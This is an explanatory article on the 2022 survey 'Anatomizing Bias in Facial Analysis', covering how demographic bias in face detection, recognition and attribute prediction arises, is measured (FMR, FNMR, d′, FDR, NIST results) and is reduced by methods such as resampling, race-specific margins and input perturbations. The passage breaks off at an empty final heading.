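# "Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis", the 2022 survey by Singh, Majumdar, Mittal and Vatsa

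## What is the survey, and what has it been used for?

Facial analysis software finds a face in a picture, works out whose face it is, or infers something about the person, such as age or gender. Banks and phone makers use this software to check customers, airports to check passengers, and police forces to look for suspects. Since about 2011, researchers have repeatedly found that these systems work better for some groups of people than for others. A 2011 study compared algorithms from East Asian and Western research groups, and each set did better on faces from its own part of the world. The best-known result came in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that label faces as male or female. They found a gap in accuracy of 34 percentage points between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women, as Yucer, Tektas and colleagues recount in *Racial Bias within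 Face Recognition* (2024).

In facial analysis research, "bias" means a difference in a system's performance between demographic groups, whether or not anyone intended it.

*Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis* (Singh, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research in eight pages. It names four sources of bias, describes how researchers detect bias, classifies the methods for reducing it, and lists five open problems.

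### Authors and publication

Richa Singh, Puspita Majumdar, Surbhi Mittal and Mayank Vatsa wrote "Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis". All four listed the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur as their affiliation, and Majumdar also listed IIIT-Delhi, a technical university. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in December 2021 and presented it in February 2022 at AAAI-22, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, in one oral session and two poster sessions. It appeared in the conference proceedings that June, on pages 12351–12358.

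The survey appeared in the Senior Member Presentation Track of the 2022 AAAI conference, not in the main track, where papers usually report one specific contribution. In the Senior Member track, established researchers give a broad talk on a well-developed body of research or a promising new topic. AAAI, the association that runs the conference, listed ten "Blue Sky" talks and six summary talks in the track that year, and the survey was one of the six. It is therefore best read as the written companion to an overview talk. Its eight pages leave room to place a method in a category and describe its idea, but seldom to compare its results with those of other methods.

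### What it covers, and how the authors chose the literature

The survey covers three tasks. Face detection means locating faces in an image. Face recognition means deciding whose face it is, or whether two images show the same person. Attribute prediction means inferring a property such as gender, age or expression from the face.

Singh and colleagues contrast this scope with that of *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020), which covered all biometrics, the automated recognition of people by any bodily or behavioural trait, such as fingerprints, irises or faces. The narrower scope probably left out little, because most of the studies that Drozdowski and colleagues found were about faces, with far fewer on other traits (chiefly fingerprints). Most of the studies they found examined recognition.

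In the abstract, Singh and colleagues promise a "systematic review". In medicine and much of social science, this term means that the reviewers state which databases they searched, which search terms they used, and how they decided which studies to include. Singh and colleagues state no search or selection procedure, so a reader cannot repeat the search or tell whether a missing study was excluded or overlooked. The number of papers under each heading is also not a reliable measure of where research effort has gone.

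Six of the cited works come from the authors' own group. Majumdar is first author of three (one from 2020, two from 2021). Shruti Nagpal, who is not an author of the survey but has published on bias in face recognition with Singh and Vatsa, is first author of the other three (one from 2019, two from 2020). Active researchers can hardly avoid citing themselves, and nothing suggests that these six don't belong. But the survey gives no rule for inclusion, so nobody outside the group can check that they met the same standard as the other cited works.

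### How face verification works

Much of the evidence on bias in face recognition consists of error rates, which depend on a choice the system's operator makes. The simplest case is verification, in which a system decides whether two images show the same person. Kotwal and Marcel (2025) describe the standard procedure in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*.

Software first finds the face in each image and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512 of them) that stands for the face. Training has pushed the embeddings of one person's images close together and those of different people apart. The system next computes a similarity score for the two embeddings. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

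s = (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two embeddings. Finally the system compares s with a threshold, τ. If the score is above τ it declares a match, and otherwise a non-match.

This can go wrong in two ways. A genuine pair is two images of the same person, and an impostor pair is two images of different people. The false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) are then:

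FMR(τ) = impostor pairs scoring above τ ÷ all impostor pairs

FNMR(τ) = genuine pairs scoring τ or below ÷ all genuine pairs

Raising the threshold lowers the FMR, because fewer impostor pairs pass, and raises the FNMR, because more genuine pairs fail. As long as the scores of genuine and impostor pairs overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors.

An example with invented numbers shows how bias enters. Suppose the scores for genuine and impostor pairs in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. Genuine pairs average 0.70 in both groups. Impostor pairs average 0.20 in group A but 0.25 in group B, so the system scores two strangers from group B as slightly more alike, on average, than two strangers from group A. The operator sets a single threshold of 0.50, which is three standard deviations above the impostor average for group A but only two and a half above the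 average for group B.

| Group and threshold | False matches per 100,000 impostor pairs | FMR | False non-matches per 10,000 genuine pairs | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0.50 | 135 | 0.14% | 228 | 2.3% |
| B, at 0.50 | 621 | 0.62% | 228 | 2.3% |
| B, at 0.55 | 135 | 0.14% | 668 | 6.7% |

A small shift in the average score gives group B 4.6 times as many false matches as group A. A report that pooled the two groups in equal numbers would show an FMR of 0.38%, which is neither group's actual rate. The operator can lower group B's FMR to group A's by raising group B's threshold to 0.55, but the system then rejects almost three times as many of group B's genuine pairs as before, so the disparity moves from false matches to false non-matches.

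The more harmful error depends on how the system is used. At a locked door, a false match lets in a stranger, while a false non-match keeps out someone who is allowed in. In a police search, a false match is the greater danger. Kotwal and Marcel mention a Black person in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false match.

Real systems have behaved much like this artificial example. Kotwal and Marcel report a study by Cavazos and colleagues in which East Asian faces needed a higher threshold to reach a comparable rate of false matches. They also report a study by Krishnapriya and colleagues in which African-American subjects had a higher FMR and Caucasian subjects had a higher FNMR. A single threshold would produce this second pattern if one group's genuine and impostor scores were both higher than the other's.

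Drozdowski and colleagues distinguish *differential performance*, a difference between groups in the distribution of scores (here 0.20 against 0.25), from *differential outcomes*, which are differences in FMR and FNMR at a fixed threshold. Changing group B's threshold altered the outcomes but not the scores. The distinction also matters for comparing studies. According to Kotwal and Marcel, most researchers set one threshold from the error rate of the whole test population, but some set it from a single group, such as white subjects. Two studies of the same system could report different gaps for that reason alone.

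FMR and FNMR apply only when a system compares faces. Researchers typically measure face detection by the share of faces found, and attribute prediction by the share of correct labels.

### What later researchers have cited it for

Singh, Majumdar, Mittal and Vatsa were among the first to build on their survey. With their colleague Kartik Thakral, they cited it as background on bias in *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (Mittal, Thakral and colleagues, 2022), a study of face detection, the task that had received the least attention. The team collected 1,200 images from the web, marked the 1,774 faces in them by hand, and ran four existing face detectors on a test portion of 288 faces. They counted a face as found if the area shared by the detector's box and the hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

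All four detectors found women's faces more often than men's. MTCNN, an early and popular detector, found 85.5% of women's faces and 72.8% of men's, while the newer RetinaFace found 90.6% and 85.8%. Part of this gap is probably an artefact. When Mittal and colleagues looked at the supposed misses of the two best detectors, they found that many of the detections were good. The human annotators had drawn loose boxes and the detectors tight ones, and for small faces, which affected the men's results badly in this test set, the difference was enough to fail the overlap rule. The study addresses a gap in the literature, but its headline figures are weaker evidence of how detectors treat men than they first appear.

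Kotwal and Marcel cite the survey once, at the start of their section on bias mitigation. It is one of four references they give for the common division of methods for reducing bias into pre-processing (which acts on the data), in-processing (on the training of the model) and post-processing (on the model's output). Singh and colleagues do not use that division, so the citation is a loose one. Kotwal and Marcel's introduction names earlier reviews of fairness in biometrics but does not list the survey among them.

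A third citation comes from *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), in which Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues checked five face datasets for missing groups and then built a more balanced one. They cite the survey and two other papers in the first sentence of their related work section, for the general claim that fairness research has matured from broad discussion to rigorous measurement, but their method does not depend on the survey.

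Bahiru and colleagues took much more from a later paper by three of the survey's authors, which, unlike the survey, gave them a tool they could use. In *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*, written with researchers at Meta, Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023) listed the subgroups that a face dataset ought to contain: three categories of sex, nine of ethnicity, six of skin tone and ten of age. They then scored each dataset on "inclusivity", the share of the listed subgroups that it contains. A dataset labelled only "male" and "female" gets two thirds for sex, because the list also has "other". Bahiru and colleagues use this ratio and credit the journal version of the paper for their own list, which leaves out skin tone and shifts the two youngest age bands slightly.

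These three papers use the survey as a general reference on bias. None of them adopts its classification of methods or tests any of its claims. Three papers are too few to describe its reception as a whole. However, the 2024 journal version of Yucer and colleagues' survey, which covers a closely related subject, has more than 200 references and does not cite "Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis".

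### How its scope compares with later surveys

Later surveys are longer, and most are narrower. Yucer and colleagues, who first posted theirs in May 2023, cover only racial bias in face recognition. They trace it through four stages: taking the image, locating the face, representing it, and making the final decision. They also discuss at length what "race" means as a category. Kotwal and Marcel also cover only recognition. They focus mainly on race and ethnicity, but include gender, and discuss age only where it is directly relevant.

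Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) instead cover computer vision as a whole in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, including object detection, action recognition, image captioning and image generation, so faces are one subject among many. They also count as bias some problems unrelated to demographics, such as a model recognising an action by its usual background.

The survey by Singh and colleagues falls between these. Of the three surveys confined to faces, only this one covers detection, recognition and attribute prediction together. Kotwal and Marcel explicitly exclude detection and attribute prediction, and Yucer and colleagues discuss detection only as a step towards recognition. Neither would be much use to a reader interested in bias in age estimation, for example.

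## Where does the survey say bias comes from, and how is it detected?

Singh and colleagues divide a facial analysis system into four stages and identify a possible source of bias at each: the dataset, the pre-processing of images, feature extraction and training, and the final prediction. Developers can use this division to decide where to look for bias, but bias found at one stage may have started at an earlier one, because faults carry through to later stages.

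### The dataset

The usual explanation for racial bias is that training sets contain too many white faces, and the usual remedy is to balance them. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tested that remedy in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. They drew 89 training sets from BUPT-Balancedface, which has 7,000 people in each of four categories (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). Every set had 5,000 people with 18 images each, and only the racial mix differed. They trained models on these sets and tested them on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), a verification test with 6,000 image pairs per category. They measured bias as the variance of a model's accuracy across the four categories, which is zero when the model is equally accurate on all of them.

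These are some of their results for ArcFace, a widely used recognition method (accuracies in percent):

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 25% each | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, rest equal | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| African only | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
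| Caucasian only | 66.5 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 40.9 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

Training on the balanced set produced more bias than training on the set with slightly more African faces or the set with only African faces. Singh and colleagues summarise this as less bias after training on "a specific subgroup" than on balanced data, but that holds only for the African subgroup. Training on Asian, Indian or Caucasian faces alone gave a higher variance than training on the balanced set.

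The headline comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Gwilliam and colleagues give no error bars for the mixes, and with 6,000 test pairs, each accuracy is uncertain by about half a percentage point from chance alone. Another 22 of their mixes are close to balanced, with every group between 23% and 30%, and their variances average 11.4. All but one of the 22 have a lower variance than the balanced set, including one tilted towards Caucasian faces, so the balanced set's 13.5 seems to be high partly by chance. Still, the four sets that raised only the African share (to 30%, 40%, 60% and 100%) all had variances between 8.2 and 9.5, so some advantage for African-heavy data seems real.

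The groups also differed in ways that equal numbers did not correct. Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training images than in the test images. Gwilliam and colleagues reasoned that if this mismatch explained the result, an even split between African and Caucasian faces should have been the fairest mix, but its variance was 15.2.

A measure of bias means little unless accuracy is reported with it. The last row of the table is the least biased of all 89 mixes, but it is a poor choice because accuracy on Caucasian faces fell by almost nine points while accuracy on African faces stayed the same. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, found the same problem when they asked general-purpose AI models whether two photographs showed the same person. One model had an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where FMR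 and FNMR are equal) of 33.7%, compared with 5.1% for a specialised face model, yet the general-purpose model's false match rates were more equal across ethnic groups.

### Pre-processing, training and prediction

Many systems check the quality of a face image before they enrol a person. Singh and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Terhörst and colleagues tested four algorithms that make this check. The algorithms favoured frontal poses and disfavoured Asian and African-American faces. They also showed a bias affecting children under seven. Such bias is easy to miss because a system never compares the face of someone it turns away at enrolment with another face, so the failure isn't counted in the false match rate (FMR) or the false non-match rate (FNMR).

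The study that the survey cites for the training stage is a weaker fit. In 2019, Kortylewski and colleagues used synthetic faces to show that networks do not fully separate a person's identity from head pose. That is a fault in what the network learns, but as Kotwal and Marcel point out in their review, it concerns pose rather than demographic groups. They describe a better example from after the survey, a 2023 study in which Dooley and colleagues found that network architecture and training settings strongly influence the gaps between groups.

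For the prediction stage, Singh and colleagues cite their own group's 2021 work on biased predictions from distorted images, but don't give its result. Because the distortion is already in the input image, this example could equally belong under pre-processing. A better example is another paper they cite, in which Robinson and colleagues (2020) found that the best decision threshold differed between groups. Using one global threshold therefore introduces bias when the system makes a decision.

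### How researchers detect bias

The most direct way to detect bias is to compare error rates between groups. The tester labels the people in a test set by group, runs the system at one fixed setting and calculates each group's error rate. *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, used this method to test three commercial gender classifiers. They assembled photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries and graded each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale from dermatology. Looking at skin tone and gender together, they found a 34-point gap in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Separate averages for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated this gap.

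The best-known success for balanced data also involves *Gender Shades*, which tested Microsoft's classifier among others. Microsoft then rebalanced its datasets and quickly made large gains in performance on Black women, according to a policy report from the Federation of American Scientists, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). This need not contradict Gwilliam and colleagues, because correcting a severe shortage of some faces can help a great deal even if an exactly equal mix is not the best one.

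Error rates depend on the threshold, so a second method compares similarity scores directly. The tester computes scores for genuine and impostor pairs within each group and compares the two distributions. In 2020 Albiero and colleagues found that women's impostor scores were higher than men's and their genuine scores lower. The two distributions are therefore closer together for women, who get more false matches and more false non-matches than men at the same threshold. According to Kotwal and Marcel, the difference persisted with balanced training data and neutral expressions.

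A common summary of how far apart the distributions lie is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = |μ_G − μ_I| / √(½(σ_G² + σ_I²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the genuine (G) and impostor (I) scores. In the invented example used earlier to explain thresholds, d′ is 5.0 for group A and 4.5 for group B, whatever threshold the operator picks. Kotwal and Marcel (2023), in *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition*, argue for measures of this type because they use every pair, while error rates reflect only the pairs on the wrong side of the threshold. The drawback is that people experience the errors. Two groups can have different distributions and similar error rates.

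Researchers use other methods to look for the reason behind a gap. An activation map is a heat map laid over the input image, showing which regions contributed most to the network's output. Researchers average the maps for each group and compare the results. Nagpal and colleagues (2019) found that networks relied most on particular regions of the face, and that these regions varied between ethnic groups. They also found that networks, like people, had own-race and own-age biases. The maps suggest a possible reason for a gap, but a network could rely on different regions for different groups and still be equally accurate for all of them.

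Testing classifiers on counterfactual faces comes closer to an experiment. Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) generated versions of a face that varied in gender or ethnicity and were meant to keep everything else the same, then ran classifiers on them. If the output changes, the classifier depends on the altered attribute or on something else the generator changed with it. These are hard to separate because a generator trained on ordinary photographs may add make-up or a smile when it makes a face more feminine.

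Finally, researchers can inspect the model's internals. With InsideBias (2021), Serna and colleagues trained models on unbalanced data and examined the features they had learned, to judge a model by how it represents faces rather than by its performance. In a companion study, they looked for signs of bias in the model's weights. Acien and colleagues (2018) recovered gender and ethnicity from pre-trained face recognition networks with nearly 95% accuracy. Singh and colleagues take this as a clear sign that the networks use demographic information in their predictions. That conclusion goes too far, because an embedding can contain information that doesn't affect which faces match.

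### The dispute over skin tone

Muthukumar (2019) tested whether dark skin causes errors in gender classification, as many readers had concluded from *Gender Shades*, which sorted people by skin tone. Muthukumar changed the skin tone in face images, ran gender classification on them, and found that skin tone alone did not drive the bias. The results suggested that the structure of the lips, eyes and cheeks contributed to it. Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) studied face recognition and found no conclusive evidence that darker skin leads to higher error rates.

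Cook and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion at the Maryland Test Facility, a US laboratory that tests biometric systems on volunteers. They found that skin reflectance, the amount of light the skin returns, predicted performance better than race did. Transactions took longer and were less accurate for people with darker skin, though the size of the effect varied widely between systems. Kotwal and Marcel, who report all three studies, attribute the longer times mainly to trouble capturing the image or finding the face in poor light. Later work at the same facility, on 158 systems, again linked low reflectance to lower accuracy.

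These results conflict less than they seem to. Muthukumar altered existing photographs, so the experiment could not detect problems with the camera or the lighting. Cook and colleagues tested the whole process, including capture. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction on its results page, *FRTE Demographics*. False negatives depend strongly on image quality, and underexposure of dark skin can increase them. False positives arise mainly because two faces are anatomically alike, and they occur even in excellent photographs. On this account, skin tone matters much more when a system fails to recognise someone than when it confuses two people. The distinction is not sharp, since Wu and colleagues (2023) found that under- or overexposed images also raised false match rates.

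Singh and colleagues cover only part of this dispute. They report Muthukumar's result, cite Krishnapriya and colleagues for their work on thresholds but not for their finding on skin tone, and leave out Cook and colleagues.

### The gender gap

Researchers have taken a similar argument about women further. Kurz and colleagues (2025) found that the gender gap in recognition accuracy disappeared when they compared men and women with the same non-demographic facial attributes. They concluded that the gap comes more from social conventions of appearance than from gender itself. Bhatta and colleagues (2023) had reached nearly the same result by balancing their test images for how much of the face the hair covers. However, Kotwal and Marcel list work by Pangelinan and colleagues (2024) in which women's false match rate stayed higher after the team controlled for other factors.

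This research supports Singh and colleagues' suggestion that non-demographic characteristics in face images might cause biased predictions. It changes the explanation of the gap more than the gap's effect, because the system still works less well for a woman whose hair covers part of her face.

### Face detection, the missing task

The survey has a section on understanding bias in "face detection and recognition" but describes no study comparing how often detectors find the faces of different groups. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, a later paper by the same authors, addresses this gap by studying four face detectors.

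Mittal and colleagues compared detection rates by skin tone as well as by gender. They measured disparity as the standard deviation of the detection rates across groups, which for two groups is half the gap. When detections had to overlap the hand-drawn box by 60% instead of 50%, the disparity across skin tones was 8.4 percentage points for MTCNN, 5.9 for BlazeFace and 7.0 for RetinaFace. They then trained part of MTCNN further on their own images. Its average accuracy across genders rose from 64% to 86%, but the gender disparity grew from 7.4 to 8.7 points, and a gender-balanced training set reduced it only to 8.4. Balancing by skin tone worked better, cutting the skin-tone disparity from 8.4 to 5.6. These figures are rough because the test set had only 288 faces across six skin tones.

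### Fairness metrics and the ISO standard

Singh and colleagues define no fairness metric, so their readers learn that gaps exist but get no scale for comparing them. One was available at the time. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel published the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) in 2021. It takes the largest difference between any two groups, d_i and d_j, in each type of error at threshold τ:

A(τ) = max |FMR_di(τ) − FMR_dj(τ)|

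B(τ) = max |FNMR_di(τ) − FNMR_dj(τ)|

FDR(τ) = 1 − (αA(τ) + (1 − α)B(τ))

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much false matches count relative to false non-matches. A score of 1 means the groups have identical error rates. Because FDR uses differences, disparities between small error rates barely affect it. In the invented example, group B had 4.6 times as many false matches as group A at the shared threshold, yet with α at one half, the FDR is an almost perfect 0.998.

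Ratios avoid that problem but become unstable when the lowest error rate approaches zero. NIST therefore prefers to divide the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. It also reports the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, now covers this kind of testing. According to ISO's abstract (2024), it sets requirements for estimating and reporting differences between demographic groups, including differences in failures to enrol or capture a face, scores, recognition errors and processing time. It also covers statements of statistical uncertainty. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) lists the Gini coefficient and the ratio to the geometric mean as mandatory, but Öztürk and colleagues write that testers should report differences and ratios for each group and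 that the standard prescribes no single fairness metric. Both accounts can be true if testers must report two summary measures and neither serves as the overall verdict. A revision began in January 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body.

### Where the differences stand now

The survey's most surprising omission is NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects, which covered more than 100 commercial algorithms. NIST has kept testing since. To measure false matches, it compares high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with the threshold set so that each algorithm's overall false match rate (FMR) is 3 in 100,000.

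In the March 2025 results, false non-matches varied fairly little between groups, but false matches varied enormously. The Federation of American Scientists averaged the results for the ten most accurate algorithms and found that the FMR was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. For the single best algorithm, it was 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, roughly one in 50 compared with one in 15,000. Even a gap that large would lower the FDR by only about 0.01, assuming equal weights and equal FNMRs.

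The extreme ratios deserve caution because small subgroups give noisy estimates, and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds to the noise. Country of birth is also a proxy for race, and cameras, lighting and labelling errors may differ between countries. Brendan Klare told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5, but he is chief scientist of a company that sells face recognition. NIST's images are also much better than the surveillance stills that police often use.

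Group size also complicates searches of a large database, because a larger group offers more chances for a false match. In one example on NIST's slides, West African women set off false alarms about 19 times as often as Eastern European women. The database held fewer West African women (10,675) than Eastern European women (27,994), so group size cannot explain that gap. In another highlighted result, the difference stayed within a factor of three.

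Developers seem to have some control over the problem. The Federation followed companies that had submitted several versions of their software to NIST. Some cut both the absolute and relative gaps within two or three years. For others, the relative gap stayed the same or grew, even as better overall accuracy shrank the absolute gap.

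## How do the methods for reducing bias work?

Singh and colleagues sort the methods by task, with one list for detection and recognition and another for attribute prediction. They group each list loosely by technique: new loss functions and networks, adversarial training, additions to already trained models, and generated images. (A loss function is the formula that scores a network's mistakes during training.) They call this a taxonomy, but they describe it only in prose, and its classes overlap. RamFace, which trains with a different margin for each race, appears among the loss functions. A method by Wang and Deng also varies the margin by race and generates no images, but it appears in the paragraph on generated images.

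Kotwal and Marcel's division is easier to apply because it depends on when the developer intervenes. The table classifies six methods under both schemes. Kotwal and Marcel do not list the fourth and fifth methods, so the table places those two in their scheme based on its definitions.

| Method | Place in the survey | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling rare faces | Recognition: losses and networks | In-processing |
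| Race-specific margins | Recognition: generated images | In-processing |
| Separating identity from demographics | Recognition: adversarial | In-processing |
| Generating balanced images | Attributes: generated images | Pre-processing |
| Adding a learned pattern to the input | Attributes: trained models | Pre-processing |
| Shifting similarity scores | Recognition: trained models | Post-processing |

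The boundaries between categories are unclear in this scheme too. Kotwal and Marcel list sampling strategies under pre-processing, but they class the resampling method as in-processing, presumably because it chooses images while the network trains.

### Resampling rare faces

*Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2019) describes a face detector that finds the rare faces in its own training data. The detector contains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and then rebuilds the image from them. The network can rebuild faces well only if the latent variables capture the main ways faces vary, such as skin tone, pose and hair, so it learns these features without anyone having to label them.

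At each pass through the data, the algorithm counts how common each value of each latent variable is. It then draws training image x with probability

W(x) ∝ ∏ᵢ 1 / (Qᵢ(x) + α)

where Qᵢ(x) is the share of faces whose value for latent variable i is similar to that of x, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose 20% of faces share a common value of one variable and 1% share a rare one. With α at 0.01, the algorithm draws a face with the rare value about ten times as often as an otherwise similar face with the common one. With α at 0.1, the ratio is only 2.7.

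Amini and colleagues tested the detector on the parliamentarians' photographs from *Gender Shades*. With the strongest correction, average accuracy rose from 95.1% to 97.4%, and the variance across the four combinations of skin tone and gender fell from 28.8 to 9.4. Accuracy for darker-skinned men rose considerably but never reached that for lighter-skinned men, which barely changed. Every test photograph contained a face, so these figures reflect missed faces but not false detections. Kotwal and Marcel know of no similar test on face recognition.

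### Race-specific margins

Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, changed the loss function instead. A recognition network such as ArcFace learns by sorting training images into thousands of people. Each person has a centre in the space of embeddings, and θ_y is the angle between an image's embedding and the centre of the right person, y. ArcFace adds a margin, m, to that angle:

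L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(c≠y) e^(s·cos θ_c) ) ]

Here s is a scaling constant and the sum runs over everyone else in the training set. Suppose an image lies 40° from its own person's centre and 60° from the nearest other person's. With a margin of 0.3 radians (17°), the loss treats the image as 57° from its own centre, which is still nearer than the other, so the penalty is small. With a margin of 0.6 (34°), the image counts as 74° away, farther than the other centre, and the large penalty pushes the network to place it closer to its own.

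In the ArcFace version, Wang and Deng kept the margin at 0.3 for Caucasian faces and let it range from 0.3 to 0.6 for Indian, Asian and African faces. They chose the values by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward. They first trained a trial network, and for each pass through the data they raised, lowered or kept one group's margin. The reward was how much the change narrowed the gap between that group and Caucasian faces in how tightly each person's images cluster and how far apart different people lie. A small network learned from these trials which adjustment to make, then adjusted the margins while the actual recognition network trained.

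These are results on RFW, in percent. BUPT-Globalface, the first training set, roughly follows the racial make-up of the world's population. Softmax is the same kind of loss without a margin. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the four accuracies.

| Training set and loss | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globalface, Softmax | 95.6 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 2.48 |
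| with race-specific margins | 94.5 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 0.44 |
| Globalface, ArcFace | 97.4 | 95.7 | 94.6 | 93.9 | 1.53 |
| with race-specific margins | 97.1 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 0.93 |
| Balancedface, ArcFace | 96.2 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 1.11 |
| with race-specific margins | 96.3 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 0.73 |

(Wang and Deng print 0.93 for the last spread, but their four accuracies give 0.73.)

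Wang and Deng also tried fixed margins, larger for groups with fewer images, and these sometimes produced most of the improvement without reinforcement learning. For ArcFace trained on Globalface, fixed margins cut the spread from 1.53 to 1.10, compared with 0.93 for learned margins. For Softmax, the fixed margins cut it only to 1.90, and most of the improvement came from learning the margins.

### Separating identity from demographics

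Gong, Liu and Jain (2019), in *Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation*, tried to remove demographic information from the embedding. Their network, DebFace, turns an image into four lists of numbers, one each for identity, gender, age and race. Each list has its own classifier, which learns to predict that list's attribute.

The adversarial part sets the classifiers against the encoder, the part of the network that produces the lists. The gender classifier, for example, also receives the identity list, and the encoder has to make that list useless to it. The loss is

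L_adv = −Σ_k (1/K) log p_k

where K is the number of categories and p_k is the probability that the classifier gives to category k. With two categories, a classifier that is 90% sure produces a loss of 1.20, while one that can only guess produces 0.69, the minimum. Training lowers this loss by changing the encoder alone, so the classifier cannot lower it by simply getting worse at its job. A fifth classifier tries to tell real combinations of the four lists from shuffled ones, and the encoder learns to defeat that too.

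Gong and colleagues report less bias in recognition and attribute prediction. However, information about gender and race helps to tell people apart, so removing it can reduce accuracy. They therefore added a second network that restores this information for users who prefer accuracy.

The method assumes that an embedding without demographic information is unbiased, which is only partly true. If men's and women's embeddings had the same distribution, similarity scores between two random men would be distributed like those between two random women, and false match rates would be equal. But the embeddings of one woman's images could still vary more than those of one man's, which would give women more false non-matches.

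### Generating balanced images

A classifier learns shortcuts when two attributes occur together in its training data. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, give the example of a hat classifier that may come to rely on glasses if people in the photographs often wear both. They removed this correlation with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers, z, into a realistic face.

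They generated 10,000 faces, labelled them with existing classifiers, and found two directions in the space of z: w_t, along which the target attribute (hat) changes, and w_g, along which the protected attribute (glasses, in this example) changes. For each z they then computed a partner, z′, with the same hat score and the opposite glasses score:

z′ = z − 2 · [(w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − (w_g·w_t)²)] · (w_g − (w_g·w_t) w_t)

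Both directions have length 1, and b_g is a constant. In two dimensions, take w_t = (1, 0), w_g = (0.6, 0.8), b_g = 0 and z = (1, 1). The hat score is 1 and the glasses score is 1.4. The formula gives z′ = (1, −2.5), which keeps the hat score at 1 and changes the glasses score to −1.4. Moving z backwards along w_g would have changed the hat score too, because the two directions are not perpendicular.

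Ramaswamy and colleagues added 160,000 such pairs to 162,770 real celebrity photographs. In the main experiments, the protected attribute was gender expression. Classifiers trained on the combined data improved on several fairness measures, while their average precision (a summary of accuracy over all thresholds) stayed about the same. One weakness is that a classifier trained on the original, biased photographs supplies the target label for both images in a pair, so its mistakes pass into the new data.

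### Adding a learned pattern to the input

*Subgroup Invariant Perturbation for Unbiased Pre-Trained Model Prediction* (2021), by Majumdar, who also co-wrote the survey, Chhabra and colleagues, presents a method that leaves the trained model unchanged. The method learns one faint pattern and adds it to every image before the model classifies it. The pattern is the same size as the image, 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, so the method has to learn only 12,288 numbers.

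The pattern, N, starts as all zeros. The algorithm adds it to each training image X and squeezes the result back into the normal range of pixel values:

T = ½ (tanh(X + N) + 1)

It passes T to the frozen model, measures how far the model's probability for the correct answer falls short of 1, and averages this shortfall within each subgroup. It then adjusts N to reduce the shortfall and repeats these steps.

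In one test, a race classifier trained on the MORPH dataset was applied to faces from another dataset, UTKFace. It misclassified 34.0% of light-skinned faces and 18.6% of dark-skinned faces. With the pattern, the error rates were 14.6% and 19.7%. Ordinary retraining on UTKFace, which has fewer dark-skinned faces, gave error rates of 4.9% and 46.4%. In another test, the pattern brought a gender classifier's error rate to 33.9% for both men and women, which is equal but high.

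The pattern's advantage over retraining may come partly from weighting subgroups equally rather than from changing the input. Majumdar and colleagues averaged the loss within each subgroup when they learned the pattern, so a small subgroup counted as much as a large one, but they describe no such weighting for the retraining.

### Shifting the similarity scores

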